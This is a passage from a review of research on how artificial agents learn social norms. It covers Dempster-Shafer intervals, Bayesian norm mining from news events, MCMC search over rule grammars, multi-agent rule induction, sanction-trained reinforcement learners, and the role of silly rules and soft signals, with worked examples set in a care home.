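Agent 1's interval for talking in the library is as wide as its interval for reading there, even though people disagreed about talking and agreed about reading. Under this update rule, every clear answer narrows the interval by the same proportion, whether it is yes or no. The width therefore shows how much evidence the agent has, and the position shows how far people agree. Agent 2's intervals are narrower because it counted the doorway judgments twice. Its interval for talking in the library excludes the true figure of 42% because it mistakenly included judgments from the boardroom, where everyone permits talking.

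The agents in this test learned from people's stated judgments, which are easier to interpret than behaviour. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an observer could treat someone sitting quietly in a library as endorsing an obligation to be quiet. By the same reasoning, residents who take milk in their coffee would count as endorsing an obligation to take milk, and the intervals can't correct that mistake.

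Supporters of the Dempster-Shafer approach also argue that it needs no prior probabilities. Olson and Forbus doubt that an observer could obtain meaningful priors for norms, and they want it to be able to give less weight to unreliable speakers. The concern about priors is reasonable, but Cranefield and colleagues avoid much of it by giving all candidate rules equal priors and using only the resulting ranking. A Bayesian observer can also represent ignorance by keeping a range of possible approval rates and narrowing it as evidence arrives. A Dempster-Shafer observer still needs someone to decide how reliable each source is and how much weight to give new evidence.

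The result also depends on how the observer combines conflicting sources. Olson and Forbus use Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights from two sources, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose a nurse's remark assigns a weight of 0.6 to "permitted" and a visitor's assigns 0.5 to "forbidden", with the remainder of each uncommitted. The contradictory combination has a weight of 0.3, and after rescaling, the interval for "permitted" is [0.43, 0.71]. But if the observer had treated the nurse as completely certain, the visitor's remark would have had no effect. The weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues use does not have this problem.

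Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the intervals in Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten rooms at Penn State University, which were bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. The robot recognised the type of room in eight of them and asked up to three yes-or-no questions in each, such as whether it was allowed to talk loudly. After a single answer it set the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1]. This made learning quick but lost the main advantage of the theory, because the interval no longer represented any ignorance after one person's answer. The interval could widen only when the robot asked about the same action in another room of the same type, for example to [0, 0.5] for talking quietly in a library.

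### Looking for norms between governments

In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the Bayesian method to real behaviour. GDELT is a public database of events that software extracts from news reports. The researchers took events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019 and sorted them into 20 types, such as consulting, disapproving and fighting. They linked events that appeared in the same news reports and obtained 513,906 sequences, each describing dealings between two countries.

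Because nobody has a plan library for governments, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each event from the ones before it, and used this model as the null hypothesis. They scored 1,640 candidate norms, each of which required or prohibited one type of event, either always or after another event. The conditional norms also specified which of the two countries had to comply. The researchers counted disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations as sanctions, but not threats and attacks, which they thought were more likely to be the subject of norms than reactions to violations.

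In this study, the program estimated each candidate norm's compliance rate from the observations instead of assuming a fixed rate. If a norm applied t times and countries violated it v times, the program set the rate to (t − v + 1)/(t + 2). It estimated the rate of sanctions in a similar way.

The program found 173 candidates that explained the data better than the null hypothesis. Of these, 157 were obligations and 16 were prohibitions. Four of the five highest-ranked were:

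| Candidate obligation | Compliance rate | Share of violations sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the other country | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Consult a country that has consulted you | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Express an intention to cooperate | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Return another country's expression of intent to cooperate | 28.8% | 2.5% |

The third of these is hard to regard as a norm, since governments violated it 97% of the time and almost never faced a reaction. This result is possible because the compliance rate is estimated from the data. If the rate had been fixed at 99%, this many violations would have eliminated the candidate. With an estimated rate of 3%, the model predicts that nearly everyone will violate the rule, so the violations lower its odds only slightly.

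The logarithm of the odds for the top candidate, the obligation to consult, was 75,355. This total is large because it covers half a million sequences. If the logarithms are natural, the candidate made each sequence only about 16% more probable on average.

To check whether the improvement was due to chance, Murali and colleagues generated 58 artificial data sets from the null model. Adding the top norm improved the fit to the real data but worsened the fit to all 58 artificial sets. This is good evidence that the null model misses something, but that something may not be a norm. The model with the norm makes separate predictions for sequences with and without a consultation, so it could fit better only because friendly exchanges unfold differently from hostile ones.

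The researchers raise the difference between normal and normative behaviour. They argue that there is some reason to consider the norms they inferred genuine, because sanctions followed some violations of each one, and they ask social scientists to check the results. The sanctions are weak support, because governments criticise each other for many reasons. If a government that has just consulted another is as likely to face criticism as one that has not, the 1.1% in the table is not evidence of an obligation to consult.

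## Searching an unlimited space of rules

The Bayesian observer could learn only the rules that its designers had put on its list. Suppose the care home's rule about the television is that a visitor must ask before changing the channel, unless a resident has just handed over the remote. The home could always add more conditions and exceptions, so there are infinitely many possible rules and no list can hold them all. An observer can search among them if it has a recipe for building rules and a way to improve a rule one piece at a time. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Stephen Cranefield and Ashish Dhiman give an observer both and test it on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks.

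### Building rules from a grammar

A probabilistic grammar is a set of instructions for building expressions, in which every instruction has a probability. In Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar, the first step produces "no norm" with probability 0.5. Otherwise it leads to an obligation or a prohibition, sometimes with a permission that serves as an exception. Further steps fill in the block's colour and shape and one of three zones on the table.

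Obligations can also have conditions. In one of the paper's examples, after a circle and then a green square have gone to zone 2, the next blue triangle must go to zone 3. The grammar always allows another condition to be added to the chain, so rules have no maximum length.

A rule's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps that built it, so long rules are improbable. If each further condition had a probability of 0.3, for example, a chain of four would have a probability of less than 1%. The grammar also makes "any colour" more probable than "red". Adding a pointless exception, such as one for green triangles in an obligation about blue triangles, lowers a rule's prior without changing the behaviour it predicts.

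### Changing one branch at a time

The observer explores these rules with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that take a long series of random steps through a large set of possibilities. Each step depends only on the current position, and in the long run the walk visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. Researchers mostly use MCMC to estimate numbers. Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, adapted it to computer programs, which have a branching structure like that of rules. Cranefield and Dhiman's observer works in the same way:

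1. It generates a random starting rule from the grammar.
2. It picks a random part of the rule and removes it, along with everything that branches off it.
3. It uses the grammar to grow a new branch of the same type in the gap.
4. It compares how well the old and new rules explain the observations, then keeps or discards the change.

The comparison in the last step produces a ratio, r:

r = P(observations | new rule) / P(observations | old rule) × size of old rule / size of new rule

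If r is 1 or more, the observer accepts the change. If r is 0.3, it accepts the change with 30% probability. By occasionally accepting a worse rule, the observer can move away from a rule that no single change would improve. The prior probabilities cancel out of the formula. A simple branch has a high prior, but the grammar also generates it more often, and the algorithm corrects for that. The search still favors simple branches because the grammar seldom generates long ones.

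In an invented example, an observer watches a robot put away one red and one green block in each run. The robot chooses at random among the permitted zones, and the observer assumes that it ignores the norms in 10% of runs. The observer's current rule is "Never put a green block in zone 1", and the search proposes changing it to "Never put a block of any colour in zone 1".

| What happened in the run | Probability under the green rule | Probability under the any-colour rule | Ratio |
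|---|---|---|---|
| Neither block went to zone 1 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 1.47 |
| Only the red block went to zone 1 | 16.1% | 1.1% | 0.07 |

After four runs of the first type, r is 1.47⁴, or about 4.6, so the observer accepts the broader rule. If a fifth run puts the red block in zone 1, r for the same proposal is 0.32. The observer would then accept the broader rule about a third of the time and otherwise keep the green rule.

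Many rules have no bearing on the task, such as a rule about blue blocks when there are none to move. They explain the observations no better than "no norm" does, but there are so many of them that the search could spend much of its time on them. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore added a penalty to the method for moving to irrelevant rules. They treat a rule as relevant only if it makes the observations more probable than they would be with no norm. Moving from a relevant rule to an irrelevant one multiplies r by 0.1, and moving back divides it by 0.1. In the example, changing "green" to "blue" after all five runs would give an r of 0.16 without the penalty and 0.016 with it.

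### The robot-arm experiment

The robot had to clear five blocks from part of a table, in any order, and put each one in one of three zones. The true norm was that after a red block went to zone 1, the next block had to go to zone 2, but square blocks were also allowed in zone 3. The observer saw no sanctions, so it could learn only from where the robot put the blocks. It also knew how often the robot ignored the norm.

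Cranefield and Dhiman varied this rate from 0% to 55% in steps of five percentage points, with three trials at each level. In every trial, the observer ran ten separate searches of 4,800 steps. To spread out the searches' starting points, it generated ten times as many rules as it needed and kept those furthest from the average.

When the robot ignored the norm in no more than about a quarter of runs, the true norm or an equivalent one was the most probable of the rules the searches visited. When the robot ignored it more often, "no norm" sometimes scored better, and in some trials the searches never reached the true norm.

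The researchers also tested how an agent would behave if it adopted the rule that the searches had visited most often. Between 77% and 98% of its runs complied with the true norm (precision), and recall was between 88% and 98%. But if one of the five blocks was red, a robot with no rule at all would break the norm in at most 18% of runs, and so comply in at least 82%. It would put the red block in zone 1 a third of the time, would have another block still to place in four out of five of those cases, and would put that next block in a wrong zone at most two-thirds of the time. The agent's precision of 82% at the highest rate of non-compliance would then be no better than ignoring the norm, although the 98% it reached at 10% non-compliance clearly would be.

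A search should also pass a convergence test, which checks whether separate searches have settled into visiting the same rules equally often. The standard test compares the variation between searches with the variation within each, and the result should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer. The test needs a measure of distance between rules, so Cranefield and Dhiman counted the branches that two rules did not share. Their result rose from 1.05 to 1.24. Saad and colleagues had proved that their method eventually converges to the correct probabilities, but not that 4,800 steps are enough.

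The observer therefore can't treat how often the search visits a rule as a measure of that rule's probability. It can still calculate each visited rule's prior and likelihood directly and choose the rule with the highest product. The method is more reliable for finding a good rule than for judging how certain to be about it.

An observer does slightly worse without a list of candidate rules. On the earlier graph-travel test, where a complete list was available, the new method had slightly higher precision than the list-based observer at a violation rate of 1% (68% against 65%) but lower recall (90% against 96%). At a rate of 30%, it was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. Although the space of rules is infinite, this grammar can't produce a prohibition with a condition, or two obligations at once. Somebody also has to choose the vocabulary, and if it has no word for the weight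 of a block, the observer won't find a rule about heavy blocks.

### Letting a language model suggest the rules

Most random changes to a rule are useless, and more are wasted as the vocabulary grows. Two papers from 2025 use language models to propose better candidates, though in both the observer learns something other than norms. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, a language model writes short Python programs that might be producing an agent's observed behaviour. Bayesian inference then weights each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions.

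*Language and Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to video games whose rules the player has to discover. With five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories of a game. If another player sends the message "yellow kills you", the language model makes the search more likely to try rules in which yellow objects are deadly, and the search settles on good theories sooner. A care robot could likewise use a nurse's remark to choose which rules to consider early, while still testing them against what people did.

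### Many agents inferring rules from one another

The robot arm already had its norm and did not respond to the observer. In a real group, the observers also act, and others learn from them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) studied agents that infer rules from one another while each pursues its own goals. The agents considered 68 possible norms, built by combining simple facts about the environment. These norms form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, so the agents could not examine every set either.

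The researchers model the situation as a norm-augmented Markov game. An ordinary Markov game is a series of steps in which several agents act at once, their joint actions change the state of the environment, and each agent receives its own reward. The augmented version gives every agent beliefs about which norms the others share and a cost for breaking a norm. Let ν(h) be 1 if an agent's history h violates the norm ν and 0 if it complies, which is the reverse of the permissibility function w_n. When beliefs about separate norms are independent, the agent's adjusted reward is

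R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

where R is the ordinary reward, P(ν) is the agent's belief in the norm and C(ν) is the cost of breaking it. If an apple is worth 1, breaking the norm against taking it costs 1 and the agent's belief in the norm is 0.6, taking the apple is still worth 0.4.

The agents lived in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby and more slowly as the river got dirtier. Each agent had its own territory and looked like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The experienced agents followed five norms. These included rules against taking apples from other agents' land or from sparse patches, and rules that required farmers to pay cleaners in apples and cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty.

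### How the agents update their beliefs

Each agent assumes that all the others know the shared norms for certain and follow them while pursuing their own interests, so it doesn't have to work out what the others believe. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) had earlier proposed that people explain behaviour by norms and personal desires together. Because norms are shared, while desires differ from person to person, an observer can pool evidence about a norm from everyone it watches.

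After each step, the agent multiplies its belief in a norm by the probability of the others' latest actions if that norm held, then rescales the result. It estimates these probabilities by planning from the others' point of view and assuming they are more likely to choose better actions. Suppose a farmer can take an apple worth 1 from a neighbour's land or leave it, and nothing else matters. Under the researchers' settings, the farmer has a 27% chance of leaving it if there is no norm against taking it and a 50% chance if there is one. Each apple left alone then multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.86, and each apple taken multiplies them by 0.68. Starting from the researchers' prior of 5%, the agent would need to see ten apples left alone before its belief passed 95%.

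An agent acts on uncertain beliefs in one of two ways. With thresholding, it complies with every norm whose probability is at least 95%. With sampling, it draws a random set of norms according to their probabilities, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. Thresholding makes behaviour more consistent, while sampling leads agents to try out norms they are unsure about. Prohibitions make some actions less attractive in an agent's planning. When an obligation comes into force, the agent interrupts its search for apples and plans how to fulfil it.

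### Fast learning, with many false rules

In the first experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents for 300 steps and repeated each condition 13 times. The learner acquired most of the five norms in that time, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed, so the learner's average belief that the obligation existed reached only 0.4.

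It also accepted many rules that nobody was following. Here a norm counts as learned once its probability reaches 95%. Precision is the share of learned norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that were learned.

| Norms in force | Time elapsed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 57% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 32% | 83% |

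With five norms in force, these averages imply that the learner ended up with about four real norms and nine false ones. More observation made precision worse. One reason is that the learner updated its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one, so evidence for a real rule about a river that is 30% dirty also raised its belief in similar rules with thresholds of 35% or 40%.

The other, more fundamental reason is that the model defines a norm as holding if agents comply with it nearly all the time, even when that compliance is only a regularity. For example, the learner often concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had ever broken this rule, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so it met the definition. But agents that refused to move would be unable to clean the river, so a learner that followed the rule would be useless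 in the one situation where it applied.

### Keeping norms alive as members are replaced

The second experiment tested whether norms would outlast the agents that followed them. It began with six agents, two in each role, with limited lifespans and staggered ages. Three of them knew the norms. When an agent died, a "child" with the same role and almost no belief in any norm replaced it.

The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as the learner in the first experiment had needed. A child could watch everyone obey a prohibition, but only one other agent shared its role and therefore its obligations. Sampling made this worse because agents drew new norms every ten steps and abandoned any obligation they did not draw again. If an obligation takes 30 steps to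 fulfil, an agent that is 80% sure of it has to draw it three times in a row, which happens only about half the time. The children therefore saw many unfinished attempts, which taught them little. Li and colleagues' care-home newcomer would have the same difficulty learning a duty that only one member of staff has.

### Norms that nobody started with

In the last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three learners, one in each role, none of which knew any norms. After 300 steps, the learners agreed on some. The agents' average belief in these norms rose gradually, while the geometric mean, which stays low if even one agent is doubtful, rose sharply later, so some agents were convinced before the others. The researchers plotted only norms that ended with a belief of at least 95%, so the curves show how agreement develops but not how often it fails to develop.

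Some of the resulting norms were useful. In 8 of the 13 runs, the agents decided that egalitarians must clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. Others resembled silly rules in content, though nobody enforced them. In 6 runs, the agents came to believe they must not move while facing east.

This can happen because each agent assumes that the others know the norms. At the start, each of the 68 norms has a probability of 5%, so an agent samples about three of them at a time and tries them out. If it draws the rule about facing east, it stands still, and the others count its guess as evidence. They become more likely to sample the rule themselves. When they stand still too, the first agent takes this as confirmation, so everyone's confidence in the rule grows even though nobody has any information about it.

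One advantage of this process is that strangers can agree on a rule without a leader, a common language or any punishment, and newcomers can then learn it by watching them follow it. If norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them, as Bicchieri argues, the mistaken belief in a rule becomes true once people share it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also point to research suggesting that useless rules can help keep a system of norms stable.

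The danger is that the agents can no longer tell from the group's behaviour that the rule began as an accident. Suppose the care home buys three robots of the same design, and one of them pauses outside the kitchen to recalculate its route. The other two could infer that robots must wait there, and each robot would then see the others waiting and become more confident in the rule. If the robots saw 30 members of staff walk straight in, they might correct the mistake. But if they believed that the rule applied only to robots, they would learn nothing about it from watching the staff. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan blame the silly norms mainly on their agents' built-in motivation to comply, and they expect better norms from agents that consider strategically which norms to follow. Such agents might well drop a burdensome rule, but they would have less reason to question one that was easy to follow.

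People can also create a norm by misunderstanding what they learn from others. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), participants read about an action that was merely unsafe for a fictional people called the Glerks, such as eating poisonous purple berries. They wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next group learned about the Glerks only from these summaries. Over four generations, more and more participants left out the reason and wrote only "Don't eat the purple berries". On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.5 to 4.3, and agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The effect appeared under a wide range of starting conditions in five studies with 3,688 participants. Participants learned from written summaries and never had to obey the rule, so the studies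 show how a false belief in a norm can arise and spread, but not how obedience reinforces it.

### Testing a rule before believing it

In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) adapted Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method for simulated doctors. They suspected that silly norms come partly from groups of agents that reinforce one another's beliefs. Every 100 steps, their agents therefore acted on the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs according to the results. The researchers also smoothed the updates so that a few observations could not cause a sudden jump in belief.

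One study used two real protocols from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. One required doctors to use three specific diagnostic tests, and the other required them to attend regular teaching sessions. In each experiment, the agents considered these protocols along with six invented rules from a set of 30. After 5,000 steps with 20 agents, average belief in the two protocols was 0.87 and 0.80, higher than for any invented rule. The agents' practical tests did not always give clear results. When one agent broke the teaching rule completely, its belief in that rule jumped, but so did its belief in two of the invented rules.

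This check works because the simulation rewarded doctors for following the two protocols and penalised violations, so an agent could discover which rules mattered by trying them. Many real norms don't affect practical results in this way. If the care home expects everyone to knock twice, someone who knocks once gets in just as easily, so a robot that judged rules by their practical results would discard this one.

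For rules like that, the robot would have to watch how others respond to a violation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a sanction can provide both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply, but none of their experiments included sanctions. If an agent moved while facing east and nobody reacted, it would have some reason to doubt the rule. But if the others already believed in the rule and punished violations, their sanctions would make the mistake even harder to correct.

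## Reinforcement learners that learn from public approval and disapproval

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard learned explicit rules without ever seeing a sanction, but an agent can also learn from sanctions without forming any explicit rule. Suppose the care home kept a picture of every moment when one person could have reprimanded another, and recorded whether they did. A robot could train a neural network on these records to predict which scenes would draw a reprimand. It might then recognise the kind of scene that makes a nurse shake her head, without ever formulating the rule "Visitors must ask before changing the channel".

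*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents reinforcement learners that learn from public approval and disapproval. The agents receive their surroundings as pixels and start with no skills and no concept of a norm.

### What the classifier takes in and puts out

The agents can fire a beam that punishes whoever it hits. Whenever one agent has another in range, firing is recorded as disapproval and not firing as approval. Every agent receives the complete record from the whole group. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a shared database in which cars store every honk.

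Each agent uses the record as follows:

1. Its classifier, a neural network, takes in one image, which is what the potential punisher saw just before deciding.
2. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent reads 0.5 or more as a prediction that the group would disapprove.
3. Training compares the output with what the potential punisher did and adjusts the network.
4. When the agent has somebody in range itself, it runs its own view through the classifier. The yes-or-no prediction becomes an extra input to its policy, the network that chooses its actions.
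5. If the agent fires and the classifier predicted disapproval, it earns a bonus. If it fires against the prediction, it pays a penalty twice as large. Holding fire earns nothing either way.

A single image is enough because the agents' colour shows what work they have recently done. The researchers compare this to catching a child with chocolate on its face after it has stolen a cookie.

Agents earn the bonus only for punishing. They learn to obey because being punished lowers their reward. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps. The classifier therefore affects compliance indirectly, by leading all the agents to punish the same things. A newcomer with this design could learn from the record what the group punishes, but it would still have to be punished before it stopped doing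 those things.

In effect, the classifier estimates whether a scene draws punishment more often than average, not the probability that it draws punishment. This is because punishments are rare, so training gives punished and unpunished scenes equal total weight. Suppose the agents meet grey and red agents equally often, and punish 6% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. An ideally trained classifier would output 0.64 for grey and 0.22 for red, so it would class grey as disapproved even though 94% of grey agents go unpunished. Every agent would then earn a bonus for punishing grey agents, which would turn a slight tendency into a firm pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

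### Two games with several possible norms

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. A colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the agents would all do better if they planted only one colour. Half the agents get 2 points for each red berry and the other half get 2 for each green one, and any other berry is worth 1 point. They therefore disagree about which colour to plant, and each would rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, agents that eat without working eventually turn grey.

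The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, A3C, without the classifier and its bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the classifier, the most common berry colour took up more than half of the sites on average, compared with a third in an even mix. The group's total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used punishment.

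The researchers then changed parts of the design in the cleaning game:

- When each agent learned only from sanctions it observed directly, the group did better than the comparison agents but worse than with the public record.
- When the bonus and the penalty were both 0.9, the total reward fell slightly but still beat the comparison.
- When the classifier kept learning throughout, the total reward shot up early and then fell away.

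The last result explains why the main design freezes the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group disapproves. The behaviour can then return. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but also prevents it from adapting if the group changes its rules.

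The classifiers predicted sanctions accurately before they were frozen. The researchers decided when to freeze them by checking when accuracy passed 90%, with punished and unpunished cases counting equally. But this accuracy is partly self-fulfilling, because the agents earn a bonus for making the predictions come true. The groups also began without norms, so an observer had no established rule to recover.

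### How a bad norm takes hold

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish those who don't work, their classifiers learn to approve of blue. An agent that switches to red then risks punishment.

Under the game's growth formula, such a norm can be useful and still be a poor choice. A field of one colour produces berries about three times as fast as an even mix. If agents eat whatever they come across, an all-blue field earns the group roughly 2.25 times as much as the mix, but a third less than an all-red or all-green field. Under a red or green norm, half of the agents would earn twice as much as under the blue norm, and the other half would earn the same.

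Nothing in the design checks whether a norm helps anyone. The agents can also fire at rivals to get at their berries, and these shots are recorded as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early classifiers may have learned something like punishing anyone who competes for a visible berry. They acknowledge that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or deeply unfair norms.

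An observer in a real group would have the same problem. If the care home's staff mostly let relatives handle the remote but reprimand visitors in work clothes, a classifier trained on pictures could learn to associate work clothes with disapproval. Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian observer allows for punishments unrelated to any norm, but a classifier does not. The classifier also treats every failure to punish as approval, even if the potential punisher wasn't looking.

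### What the network cannot tell anyone

It is difficult to find out what rule a trained classifier contains. Vinitsky and colleagues had to infer it from behaviour by comparing how often agents of each colour got hit. An agent with such a classifier can't state its rule to a newcomer or check whether it contradicts another rule. From a single image, it also can't learn a rule that leaves no visible trace, such as one about the order in which somebody did two things. The researchers propose using short video clips instead.

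Another obstacle is the amount of experience these agents need. Most of the learning in the berry game took place within 100 million steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner acquired most of its norms within 300 steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents that started from pixels also had to learn to move and aim, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that producing compliant behaviour is generally harder to learn than recognising it. But even the classifier needs many examples, since each training update used 32 punished scenes and 1,024 unpunished ones. At five reprimands a day, the care robot would need most of a week to collect the punished scenes for one update.

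### Silly rules as a sign of enforcement

A newcomer also needs to know how much a group enforces its rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that silly rules help newcomers learn this. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, a people in Brazil. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke the feathers, which doesn't seem to improve the arrow, and avoid bright colours. The others mock the one man who makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. An artificial agent that learned only which steps make an arrow work would break these rules.

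In the model, members of a group meet in pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim, the other is a bystander, and an outsider may break a rule. The outsider complies only if the bystander is known to punish violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he does not. If the rule is silly, the victim's score does not change. Everybody knows the rules, but nobody knows what proportion of the members punish violations. Ignoring costs, membership is worthwhile only if more than half do.

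Silly rules add meetings without replacing the important ones. If 90% of meetings concern silly rules, a member sees ten times as many bystanders as it would without those rules, and nine out of ten of them at no risk. Suppose 60% of members punish. In a group with no silly rules, after five important meetings, there is a 68% chance that most of the bystanders a member has met were punishers. With the silly rules, the member has met 50 bystanders in the same period, and the chance is about 90%.

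The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. They first made members unsure about enforcement, although 60% still punished violations. About 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% punished violations, so that leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In both cases, members of groups with many silly rules reached the correct conclusion faster.

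These benefits depend on silly rules causing only small losses, because each punisher gives up a fraction of a point in every meeting to signal its willingness to punish. With 60% punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.1 points on average to a member who may be either victim or bystander. If signaling takes 0.02 points per meeting, a punisher in a group with 90% silly rules loses 0.2 points for every important meeting, twice what the meeting is worth, so membership becomes a net loss. In simulations with this signaling loss, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, even though their members had started with a confident and correct estimate of enforcement. Because they already had that estimate, the extra information from silly rules was of little use to them.

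The argument also depends on the model's strong assumption that someone who punishes violations of one rule punishes violations of all of them. Staff who insist that visitors wipe their feet might be lax about medicines, and a robot that had only seen them enforce the first rule would then be too confident that they enforce the rules on medicines. If the assumption roughly holds, however, frequent minor reprimands could show a Bayesian observer how likely the group is to punish a violation, which it would otherwise have to guess.

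Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that agents moving between groups should expect important rules to differ only for a reason, while silly rules can differ arbitrarily. For example, a robot transferred to another care home should expect the same rule about medicines, but not the same rule about hats at dinner.

### Silly rules as practice

Work in reinforcement learning suggests that silly rules might also help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn both how to punish and how to comply. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020).

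Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent ate one, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had done the damage. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, no berry was taboo.
- With the important rule, eating a pink berry changed the agent's colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points, and the marked agent lost 35.
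- With the silly rule added, one harmless berry was also taboo and had the same consequences.

An agent that punished an unmarked agent lost 20 points. Agents could not see their own mark, so those that broke a taboo had to work out from the punishment what they had done.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it when the important rule was in place, because punishment could follow much sooner than the poison's effect. Köster and colleagues then compared 15 independent populations that also had the silly rule with 15 that did not, dividing training into ten periods. Adding the silly rule further increased the group's total reward during the middle of training.

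| Period | t statistic | p-value | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.9 |

The last column is calculated from the t statistics and the number of populations. These effects are large, although the one in the sixth period is not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. The difference was not significant in the other seven periods, so the benefit came while the agents were still learning, roughly between 300 and 600 million steps.

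Köster and colleagues explain the result by a difference between learning to enforce rules and learning to comply with them. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whatever the agent has eaten, so practice on the silly rule also improves enforcement of the important one. Agents have to learn compliance separately for each berry, and it is easier to learn when punishment is quick and certain. Consistent with this explanation, punishment of marked agents rose before the agents began to eat fewer taboo berries. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

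Evidence from differences between populations is weaker. Under the important rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not significant. Tests of individual agents support the explanation more directly. Each agent was placed in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent, and those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and better at avoiding the poison.

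The result applies more narrowly to an agent joining an established group. The group's members already know how to punish, so the newcomer would benefit from their skill without needing a silly rule to train them. The environment also marked violators automatically and rewarded anyone who punished them, so potential punishers never had to infer a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had to learn from the record whom to punish.

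### Hints and emotional reactions

People often show disapproval without imposing a penalty. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Nest, a framework for agents that learn from such reactions as well as from sanctions. In one of its examples, a man notices that a woman in a café has symptoms of COVID-19 and becomes cold towards her. She takes this as a hint that she should have stayed at home, though he might have another reason for being cold.

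The simulation had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, that moved between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. A sanction forced an infected agent into quarantine. A "tell" was an explicit message that going out could lead to quarantine. Agents treated tells and hints as warnings of a possible sanction, weighted tells at 50% of a sanction and hints at 30%, and added them to the rewards they learned from. Bystanders in the same place could also learn from the signals.

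Tzeng and colleagues gave every society with signals the same total amount of communication to keep the comparison fair. In the Penalty society, all of it was sanctions, while in the others about half was sanctions and the rest was softer signals. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Softer signal | Infected agents who stayed home | Agents who died | Agents vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
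| Primitive | No signals at all | 61% | 41% | 82% |
| Penalty | None | 96% | 20% | 37% |
| Tell | Explicit warnings | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Emote | Expressed emotions | 95% | 29% | 33% |
| Nest | Hints | 99% | 2% | 94% |

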